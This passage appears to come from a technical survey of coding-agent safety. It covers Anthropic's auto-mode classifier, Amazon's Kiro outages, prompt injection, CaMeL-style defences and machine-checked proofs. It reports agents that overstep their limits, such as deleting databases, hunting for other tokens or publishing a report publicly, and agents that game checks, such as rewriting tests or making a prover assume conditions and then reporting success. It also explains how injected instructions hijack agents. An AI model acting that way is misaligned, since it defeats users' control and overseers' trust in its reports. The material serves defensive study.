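The default rules block production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and the destruction of files that existed before the session. They also cover `terraform destroy`, the kind of command that wiped the DataTalks.Club database. Another rule covers deleting a database or similar resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, which fits the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic's incident log includes a case that began similarly, when an agent ran into a login error and started searching for other tokens.

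The user's instructions can tighten or loosen these rules. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier should block uploads to the shared repository that it would otherwise allow. This gives some protection against constraint violations, because a second model checks the agent's actions against the instruction even if the first model fails to follow it. The protection disappears if compaction removes the instruction, so Anthropic advises users to write a deny rule if they need a guarantee. Permission has to be specific, so a user who wants to let the agent overwrite a branch's history must name both the action and the branch.

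When the classifier blocks an action, the harness sends the agent the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way and not try to get around the block. The user gets a notification and can still approve the action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. If no user is present to answer them, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues its task.

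In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

### Ten harmful actions among 10,000

In its March 2026 post, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

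Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful in the way those 52 were. At a miss rate of 17%, the classifier stops 8.3 of the 10 on average and lets 1.7 through. It also stops 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. The table compares this with other ways of checking the same actions. The last row uses an outside test, described below.

| Check | Harmful actions that run (of 10) | Harmless actions stopped (of 9,990) |
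|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| People, at the testers' rate | 8.6 | not measured |
| Classifier, first stage only | 0.7 | 849 |
| Classifier, both stages | 1.7 | 40 |
| Auto mode, at the outside test's rates | 8.1 | 1,978 |

The second stage lets one more harmful action through and spares about 800 harmless ones. Even so, most of the remaining blocks are mistakes. If *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the share of harmless actions stopped, then

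share of blocks that are justified = *h*(1 − *m*) / (*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*)

If 10 in 10,000 actions are harmful, 17% of blocks, or about one in six, stop a harmful action. If only one is harmful, the share drops to 2%. If every block led to an approval prompt, users would soon learn that most alarms are false, and approval fatigue would return. Sending the refusal to the agent avoids this, because after a false alarm the agent usually only has to try again.

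The same calculation weakens one of Anthropic's arguments. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions contained at least one refusal, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. If harmful actions are as rare as in the example, most of those refusals blocked harmless actions.

The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so between one and three of the 10 harmful actions would get through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to overwriting the branch's history.

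An outside test that focused on this kind of ambiguity got much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios based on four maintenance jobs: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. The scenarios varied in how precisely the instructions named the target and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions (19.8%).

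The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, because earlier steps had already allowed them. The classifier reviewed 91 unauthorised actions and let 64 of them (70%) through. The scenarios were meant to be difficult, so the 81% miss rate is not an estimate for ordinary work. But the range of miss rates, from 17% to 81%, shows how much auto mode depends on clear instructions. The test used an earlier version, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a Git command would discard uncommitted work.

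### Compared with people, and with Codex

In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it allowed. These commands were clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence of how auto mode handles ambiguous ones.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode, and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

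Both comparisons are with typical users. In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

OpenAI's Codex relies more on its sandbox, while Claude Code has the classifier review most commands. Codex also has an automatic mode called Auto-review. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested both products for Anthropic with 72 scenarios that used hidden text to try to take over the agent, running each scenario ten times. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review.

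Most of that difference probably comes from the models. With permission checks bypassed, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, while auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent on Claude models. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

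### Approval before release: the Amazon outages

A person can also approve an agent's work later, before it enters the shared codebase or reaches production. Amazon tightened this kind of approval after outages in late 2025 and early 2026, though it disputes much of the reporting about AI's role in them.

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in a disruption at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The disruption lasted 13 hours and affected a tool that customers use to track their costs.

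Amazon confirms a disruption to that tool in one of its 39 regions but blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong access rights. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", Amazon says in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error but objects that no person made this one. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access.

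Amazon's retail website then had four severe incidents in a week in March 2026, one of which kept customers from checking out for about six hours. The Financial Times saw an internal briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that, according to the newspaper, someone deleted this reference before the meeting. The note also said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change.

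Amazon rejects most of this account. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it says, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims, and it told Rogelberg (2026, *'Proceed with caution'*) that the sign-off requirement doesn't exist. The note may have described a plan that Amazon never carried out, but the public evidence doesn't settle this.

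A broader, temporary rule is better supported. NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems. Engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deployment. As reported, the rule did not single out AI-assisted changes, so it is compatible with Amazon's denial. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* also lists people bypassing existing authorisation requirements among the causes of the incidents.

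### Last safeguard or formality

In the one March incident that Amazon links to AI, the tool could affect the website only through an engineer, who could have rejected its advice but evidently had no reason to doubt it. A second reviewer would have helped only if they knew the wiki was out of date.

Amazon's top security engineer has since called the usual model of human approval broken, saying that "humans are not terribly consistent" (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). On this view, an approval step mostly determines whom to blame, and the evidence on approval prompts fits. People approve nearly all prompts, miss most of the dangerous commands, and often see a command without its effect. If an approved command causes damage, the record still shows that the user clicked "yes".

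The case for human approval is strongest when the question is what the user agreed to, because most of the classifier's misses are mistakes about this. Only the user knows, for example, whether "clean up the PR" was supposed to include rewriting its history. People also refuse often when they can judge what they are shown. Users reject 39% of plans, and METR estimated that maintainers would refuse about half of the AI-written changes that pass their tests.

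So it makes sense to ask people for approval rarely, and to ask about a plan, a finished change or access to a production system, where they can see what they are agreeing to. Reviews of finished changes could also become routine as agents open a growing share of pull requests, and nobody has run the planted-command experiment on pull request reviewers.

Automatic approval leaves it unclear who is responsible for the harm it fails to prevent. In auto mode, the user hasn't approved the individual command, so it is harder to blame them for approving it carelessly. But Anthropic warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety" and tells users not to rely on it for sensitive operations. A user whose database is deleted in auto mode may therefore still be blamed for not reviewing the command.

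## Hostile instructions in what an agent reads, and the CaMeL design

Auto mode can keep hostile text from its classifier, but the agent has to read tool results to do its job. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. Coding agents read much that strangers can write, including issues, web pages and the documentation of dependencies (other people's packages that a project uses). If someone reports a wrong discount to the online shop and includes instructions for AI agents in the report, an agent that follows them acts with the developer's access rights.

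Hidden instructions played a part in only 21 of the 290 file-misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, so agents' own mistakes are the more common problem. But an attacker can target the most valuable secret on the machine and reuse any attack that works.

### One stream of text

A language model receives the harness's instructions, the user's request and the contents of files as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where each part came from and train the model to give the user priority, but they can't guarantee that it will. Willison named "prompt injection" after SQL injection, in which a database runs text that was supposed to be data. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no separate channel for data.

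A model also can't recognise hostile text by checking whether the text changed its behaviour, because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, legitimate evidence changes behaviour too. A bug report, for example, is useful only if it affects what the agent does.

Training helps, and Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks in the Trajectory Labs test even with permission checks bypassed. But a real attacker can keep inventing new attacks. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that a defence that stops 99% of attacks is not good enough for security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

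The risk of data theft is greatest when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can then easily trick the agent into handing over the data. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, because the attacker then has no private data to steal, no way to instruct the agent or no way to receive the data. Coding agents often have all three because they work on private codebases, read public issues and have internet access.

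GitHub's official Model Context Protocol server provided all three by itself. In 2025, researchers showed that an agent using it could expose data from a user's private repositories in a pull request, though Willison mentions no actual victims.

Avoiding the combination doesn't prevent other kinds of damage. An agent with no secrets and no network access can still delete files or add a back door to the code.

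### Two models and an interpreter

In April 2023, Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers only by name, as in "display summary 1 to the user", and ordinary software fills in the content.

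An attacker can still tamper with the data that the plan uses. Suppose the user wants to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document, but an instruction in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), was built to close that gap. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a clear account of how it works:

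1. The privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, based on the user's request alone.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter has the quarantined model extract it in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
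5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. The system can also ask the user.

In Bob's case, the interpreter records that the address came from the notes. If the policy permits sending only to trusted addresses, the interpreter blocks sending to the attacker's address, however convincing the hidden text was.

### Fixing a bug from an issue

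CaMeL's designers tested it on tasks such as email and not on coding. But suppose the shop's code is private, anyone can file an issue, and a developer asks a CaMeL agent to "fix the bug described in issue 12". The privileged model might write this program, in which `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model:

```python
issue = read_issue(12)
path = ask_reader("Which file is at fault?", issue, FilePath)
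code = read_file(path)
patch = ask_reader("Write a fix", [issue, code], Patch)
apply_patch(path, patch)
run_tests()
note = ask_reader("Explain the fix", patch, Text)
post_comment(12, note)
```

The interpreter fetches the issue and tags it as text from an outsider. If the issue contains an instruction to upload the shop's passwords, that instruction may affect the quarantined model's output, but the model has no upload tool and the program has no upload step. At worst, the model returns the wrong path in the program's second line.

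The explanation in the last line is based on private code, so its tags mark it as readable only by the shop's staff. The issue page is public, so a policy that compares the explanation's permitted readers with the page's readers will block the comment.

The problem is in `apply_patch`, because the patch is based on the issue and so carries the outsider's tag. A policy that accepts only trusted patches would reject every fix based on the issue, including the correct one, but accepting the patch lets a hostile issue influence the shop's code, which `run_tests` then executes.

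The privileged model also wrote the program before anyone had looked at the bug, so, like Agentless, it would struggle if `total` were correct and the fault were in the checkout page.

### Security and completed tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office and personal tasks, such as paying bills. In *SecureClaw* (2026), a rerun of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The rerun used an adapted version of CaMeL, so it may understate what the original can do. *Kairos* (2026), which ran CaMeL with its policies enforced, also reports near-zero attack success and low task completion.

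Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policies halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that the system completed. A high completion score from a run without policies is therefore weak evidence of how well the complete design performs. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, a burden that CaMeL's designers acknowledge.

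Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this, 20 of them involving GitHub repositories. Each task also includes helpful instructions from a third party, such as a request to log in first, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions will fail. These are some of the results with GPT-4o:

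| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | marks untrusted text for the model | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| DRIFT | plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | adjusts the permitted tools during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | runs a program written in advance | 0.0% | 0.0% |

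CaMeL also completed no tasks, and no attacks on it succeeded, with the other three models that Li and colleagues tested. Its perfect security score means little, because an agent that can't get through its task may never reach the point where an attack would work. The zero for completed tasks is a worst case, since Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan handles badly. But debugging is much more like these tasks than like paying a bill.

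### Checking the plan and proving the tracking

CaMeLoT, one of several successors that strengthen CaMeL's guarantees, checks the entire program before any of it runs. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". CaMeLoT converts the program into a diagram of all its possible paths and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which revises the program. This avoids running a plan that would fail at the last step.

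Garby and colleagues address a different weakness in CaMeL, which has no proof that its tracking is sound. They found two ways secrets can leak despite it. Their language, LLMbda, has a machine-checked proof that, roughly, values a program may not use can't influence its protected outputs unless the program explicitly permits it. An agent written in LLMbda completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without its policies, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The proof covers the tracking, so it can't rule out harm that a policy allows.

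*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents that exchange messages. None of these three projects lets an issue determine what a coding agent does next.

### Six simpler patterns

Three of CaMeL's designers also contributed to a catalogue of simpler defences. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns, the fifth of which is CaMeL's:

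| Pattern | Restriction | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | the model picks from a list of ready-made actions and never sees their results | nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | the model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | falsify the answer about its own document |
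| Dual LLM | the privileged model handles untrusted text only by name | change the value behind a name |
| Code then execute | the model writes a complete program first | change values in the program |
| Context minimisation | the harness deletes text, such as the user's prompt, after it has served its purpose | influence the step that used it |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three designs for software engineering agents. In the first, the user must confirm sensitive actions, which is tiresome and easy to evade, since a hijacked agent could add a malicious package to the code's imports and wait for the user to install it. In the second, the agent sees only trusted documentation and code when it performs sensitive actions, which makes the agent much less useful.

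The third and safest design uses two models. The quarantined model reads a package's documentation and converts it into a bare list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. This would block most attacks, but it would also remove the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. The list might be enough for calling a well-designed library, but not for working on an issue, whose useful content is mostly a description in ordinary language.

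### When the issue decides what to do

Two of CaMeL's designers worked on *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which responds to the criticism that fixed plans are too rigid. In its design, the privileged model plans for every likely situation in advance, and the agent operates ordinary desktop programs by looking at the screen. The plans average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never runs. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

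Attackers can also use a fake button to mislead the model that reads the screen and send the program down the wrong branch. The researchers call this branch steering. They concede that designs of this kind have fundamental limits when the untrusted data specifies the necessary steps.

This limit may matter less for small bugs, since Agentless repaired many of them using steps that did not depend on the issue. But the patch still has to depend on the issue, so a hostile issue can influence code that will run.

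Another solution is to pass on very little of the bug report. In *L3M* (2026), a quarantined model reads the report and answers one question, such as whether the report describes a fault in a particular component. The harness passes on only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Hostile text can make the answer wrong but can't add anything to it. This works well for sorting bug reports, but a one-word answer doesn't contain nearly enough information to fix a bug.

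### Limiting what a misled coding agent can do

Two systems from 2026 let a coding agent read untrusted text and change its plan, and restrict the consequences instead.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, which sets permissions before any agent opens a file. A model predicts which files and commands the task will need from the user's request and the project's file names, and the harness then limits the agents to these. An orchestrating agent divides the work among helpers, each of which gets only part of the permissions. The helper that runs the tests can't edit source code, for instance, so an instruction hidden in the test output can't make it add a back door.

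The researchers tested this on five small Python repairs with instructions hidden in five kinds of places, 75 runs for each setup. All the setups used the same model and the same division of work:

| Permissions | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
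| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions hardly helped, because the attacks were requests for ordinary-looking project work that no such list would include. Comparing the last two rows shows the benefit of separate permissions most clearly. Runs with CapScope took more than twice as long as runs without restrictions, partly because agents kept retrying blocked actions.

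None of the attacks came through an issue. With a request like "fix issue 12", the model that sets the permissions would have only the issue number and some file names, and might have to allow edits almost anywhere. CapScope also can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs. The helper that writes the fix is allowed to edit source code, so hostile text that reaches the helper can influence the edit.

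Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, apply CaMeL's idea of tracking sources to shell commands. Their shell records which files a command opens and which servers it contacts, and combines their labels with that of the agent's context:

label(command) = label(context) ⊔ label(files) ⊔ label(servers)

The symbol ⊔ means that the result keeps every input's restrictions. If any input is untrusted, the command's output is too, and only people allowed to read all the inputs may read the output. Files keep their labels, so an untrusted download is still untrusted the next day.

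If the agent reads issue 12 and then the shop's private code, it can still edit files in the project folder and run the tests. But Flowsh asks the user before letting it change protected files, such as scripts that Git runs automatically, or contact a server that isn't allowed to see the code. Like YoloFS, Flowsh holds file changes back at first, but it has to check network requests before they leave.

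To test Flowsh separately from the model's own resistance, the researchers gave the simulated attacker full control of the model's output as soon as the model received hostile text. All 40 attacks failed when nobody was available to approve anything. Flowsh completed 61.8% of Terminal-Bench runs, compared with 77.9% for a sandbox that allowed everything.

With a user to approve actions, Flowsh completed 67.8% of tasks and needed 0.4 approvals per completed task. The permissive sandbox needed 9.7, but that figure counts an approval for every action the sandbox couldn't guarantee was safe. Few developers review every such action, so Flowsh would save fewer approvals over current practice than these figures suggest.

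In a second set of tasks, mostly office work, Flowsh without approvals completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that used untrusted but public data. For the dangerous combination of untrusted and private data, it completed 6 of 27 runs without approvals and 21 with them. Fixing a bug in private code from a public issue also involves that combination, whereas the Terminal-Bench files started out labelled as trusted and public. One task did involve fixing a GitHub issue, but without approvals all three attempts failed even in the permissive sandbox, so the result doesn't show whether the protection makes such tasks harder to complete.

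Labels can also be too coarse. Flowsh gives everything a shell command downloads from GitHub the same label, whether a maintainer or a stranger wrote it. The underlying dilemma, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), is that models paraphrase and mix their inputs, which can make the source impossible to trace, but distrusting everything a model derives from untrusted text could block much of its useful work.

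Flowsh resolves the dilemma for project files by letting untrusted text influence them. A hostile issue could therefore lead the agent to write a discount function that gives one customer everything for free. The edit would be in the expected file and would send no data out. Neither Flowsh nor the permissions of CapScope's code-writing helper would stop it, so someone would have to find the fault in the code itself.

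## Independent checkers and machine-checked proof

If an agent writes a discount function that gives one customer everything for free, no restriction on its access to files or networks will prevent that, so something has to check the code itself. The agent that wrote the code shouldn't be able to alter that check, because agents sometimes rewrite tests or run only some of them. The weakest independent check is a set of tests that the agent never sees. A separate agent can look for problems that no test covers, though it may share the first agent's misunderstandings. The strongest check is a proof, which covers every input, but only for requirements that someone has stated precisely.

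### Tests the agent never sees

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) withheld unit tests from the models they tested, because a model that sees the tests can easily write code that passes them and does nothing else. A company could do the same by keeping some tests where the agent can't access them and running them only on finished code.

ImpossibleBench showed that hiding the tests nearly stops agents from gaming them but also makes ordinary tasks harder to solve. Telling the agent what failed and letting it try again is a compromise, but it gradually reveals the tests. For example, after seeing "expected 45, got 50" for items at $30 and $20, the agent could return 45 for exactly those prices. Hidden tests also cover only the inputs that somebody thought of.

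### SAFEdit: a planner, an editor and a verifier

*SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Ezra Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) splits the work of making small code edits among three agents. The planner reads the user's instruction and the code, then lists the required changes and what must stay the same, but writes no code. The editor applies the list literally and leaves everything else alone. The verifier runs the tests in a sandbox. If any fail, an ordinary program condenses the log into a short report with the expected and actual values and a suggested repair. The editor can revise its work up to three times.

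SAFEdit completed 68.6% of 445 tasks from EditBench, a benchmark of editing requests that developers made in their own work. A single agent with the same model (GPT-4.1), tests and revision limit completed 60.0%. SAFEdit's first edits passed 51.2% of the time, and revision after failed tests added 17.4 percentage points. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of SAFEdit's three roles and its clearer failure reports, so either could explain its lead over the single agent.

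SAFEdit also revised its edits against the same tests that determined its score, so the 68.6% may include edits that do little more than pass them. Like Agentless, SAFEdit does rule out false claims that the tests passed. It makes at least three model calls per task, and five or six when the first edit fails.

### When every agent leaves safety to the others

More reviewers don't necessarily make a team of agents safer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because catching 27 of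 the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient on average. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

Teams running Claude Mythos Preview caught a share of the cases that was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. In a second task, which involved a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task are evidently a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on another.

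Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They had the programmers review each other's work, gave each programmer a separate reviewer, or had the manager review everything. None of these reliably helped, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models a little. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Compared with the plain team, the safety lead alone raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points, the specification alone by 15, and the two together by 32. Either measure alone worked well with some models and poorly with others.

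The researchers attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When they noticed missed cases, they were more likely to ignore them or treat them as somebody else's job. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but explained the recommender results much less clearly.

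This suggests that a checker should see the assembled program, since eight acceptable modules can form a dangerous one, and should be able to act on what it finds. The safety lead isn't an independent checker, though, because it can edit the code it judges.

### Why similar models miss the same mistakes

Suppose an agent misreads the requirements in 10% of tasks, and a reviewing agent misses 20% of wrong results. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of tasks end with an undetected error. If the reviewer tends to misread the same sentences the same way, that share can approach 10%. In the online shop, a reviewer that also reads the discount as applying to each item will approve the faulty `total` function, and any test it writes for items at $30 and $20 will expect $50.

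SAFEdit and the safety study used one model for every role in a team, so they don't show how much using different models for different roles would help. It would probably help somewhat, but different models learn from much of the same public code, and any ambiguity in the instructions would affect them all.

A check gives better protection when it has a different origin from the code. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes an agent that implemented SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to other machines, but swapped two values in the formula for deriving encryption keys. The code passed every proof the agent had set up, and the opening exchange with another machine worked. The first encrypted message then failed because the other machine was running OpenSSH, which other programmers had written from the same standard. A second program by the same agent might well have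 contained the same swap, and the two would have communicated successfully.

### Specification, proof and checker

A specification states what a program must do, precisely enough to check the program against it. A proof shows, in logical steps, that the code meets the specification for every permitted input. A checker is a program that confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that a person or a machine can construct the proof, and that only the small checker needs to be trustworthy. A proof that passes the checker is therefore reliable even if an unreliable agent wrote it.

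The languages Lean, Dafny and Verus (an extension of Rust) recur in research on machine-checked proof. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks the finished proof. Dafny and Verus turn the code and its specification into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. Whoever writes the code often has to give the solver hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop.

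Here is a sorting function in Dafny:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` is the specification. It requires that, for any two positions in the result `b`, the earlier number is no larger than the later one. The code ignores its input and returns an empty list, which has no pair of numbers that could be out of order. The proof is therefore easy, and Dafny correctly accepts the function even though it doesn't sort anything.

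The specification forgot to require that the result contain the same numbers as the input. Some repairs still leave a gap. If the result only has to have the same length, `[0, 0, 0]` is a valid answer for `[3, 1, 3]`. If it only has to contain the same values, `[1, 3]` is valid, because nothing counts the repeated 3. The specification has to compare the numbers together with how often each occurs, which Dafny calls a multiset:

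```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

With both conditions, the only valid answer for `[3, 1, 3]` is `[1, 3, 3]`. One ordinary test would also have caught the empty list, so withheld tests are still useful for code that has a proof.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found that high verification rates can hide this problem. They had Claude Opus 4.7 solve 164 short programming problems ten times each, using a method published in 2025. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no `ensures` line. For those, Dafny had established only basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops, so the 99.1% is not the share of programs proved correct. Most of the programs did work, and the method had never asked for a general specification.

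The system built by Vempaty and colleagues requires every component to have a specification and a proof that refers to that specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of its fully verified programs still failed withheld tests. Specifications that were too weak or wrong are a likely cause, although the researchers can't rule out faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests.

### Benchmarks of code with proofs

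Bursuc and colleagues introduced the word "vericoding" for generating code together with a proof from a formal specification, in contrast to "vibe coding" from a loose description. Their 2025 benchmark gave nine models up to five attempts at most tasks, with the checker's error messages in between:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
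| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The tasks differed between languages, so the table doesn't show which language is best. When the researchers inspected a sample of the successes, they judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated.

By 2026 models had become much better at writing the proofs themselves. VeriContest, a benchmark published in May, consists mainly of 946 programming-contest problems in Rust with expert-reviewed specifications. With one attempt and no feedback, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the description for 92% of the problems and a correct specification for 48%. Even when given both the code and the specification, it produced a valid Verus proof for only 14%.

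Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs for all 1,007 problems, including 61 that the benchmark's own evaluation had left out. The team translated the code and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. The agents could fill in the proofs but couldn't change the code or the theorems.

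The jump from 14% to 100% is partly due to easier conditions, because these agents could run Lean and revise as often as they liked. The researchers therefore gave Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest proofs in the original Verus format. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The published Verus proofs may have been in its training data, but nobody had written Lean proofs of these theorems before.

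So writing proofs for contest problems is no longer the main obstacle. The main obstacle may now be writing the specifications, which this experiment took from the benchmark. Ordinary programs may also be harder to prove correct than contest solutions. According to *AutoSpec* (2026), existing benchmarks don't systematically test agents on real-world code that has been mechanically translated into a proof language.

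### Security software written and proved by agents

Philipp's SSH program is part of a collection that also includes encryption routines, secure network connections and a working messaging client. The collection has 77,700 lines of Ada/SPARK, a language designed for proofs, and agents wrote all but 1,800 of them. The prover, GNATprove, confirmed 49,280 conditions. A human supervisor chose the direction and reviewed specifications, but wrote no code or proofs for the agents' parts.

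Most of the proofs rule out run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list. Only some parts, including the AES cipher and the SHA hash functions, have a proof that they compute the right result. The following remained unproved:

- that the encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers give correct results
- that the network protocols are correct and secure
- that the time a calculation takes doesn't reveal a secret (the project tested this for some routines)
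- that the code for random numbers and network connections works
- that the compiler translates the proved source code correctly

Some real defects remained despite the proofs. One encryption routine always packed two bits at a time, which is correct for the smallest security setting but wrong for the larger ones. Official test values for the larger settings exposed the error.

An agent also cheated when it couldn't prove some conditions, by inserting a command that makes the prover assume them and then reporting success. After the instructions forbade this, it excluded parts of the code from the proof instead. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) responds by separating programming from checking more strictly. People and other agents review each specification, and the harness then blocks the programming agent from editing it. A separate agent repeats every check from a clean copy,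 because the system doesn't accept an agent's evidence about its own work. Deliberate attacks on this system exposed six failures in the tools that enforce the rules, which Philipp then fixed.

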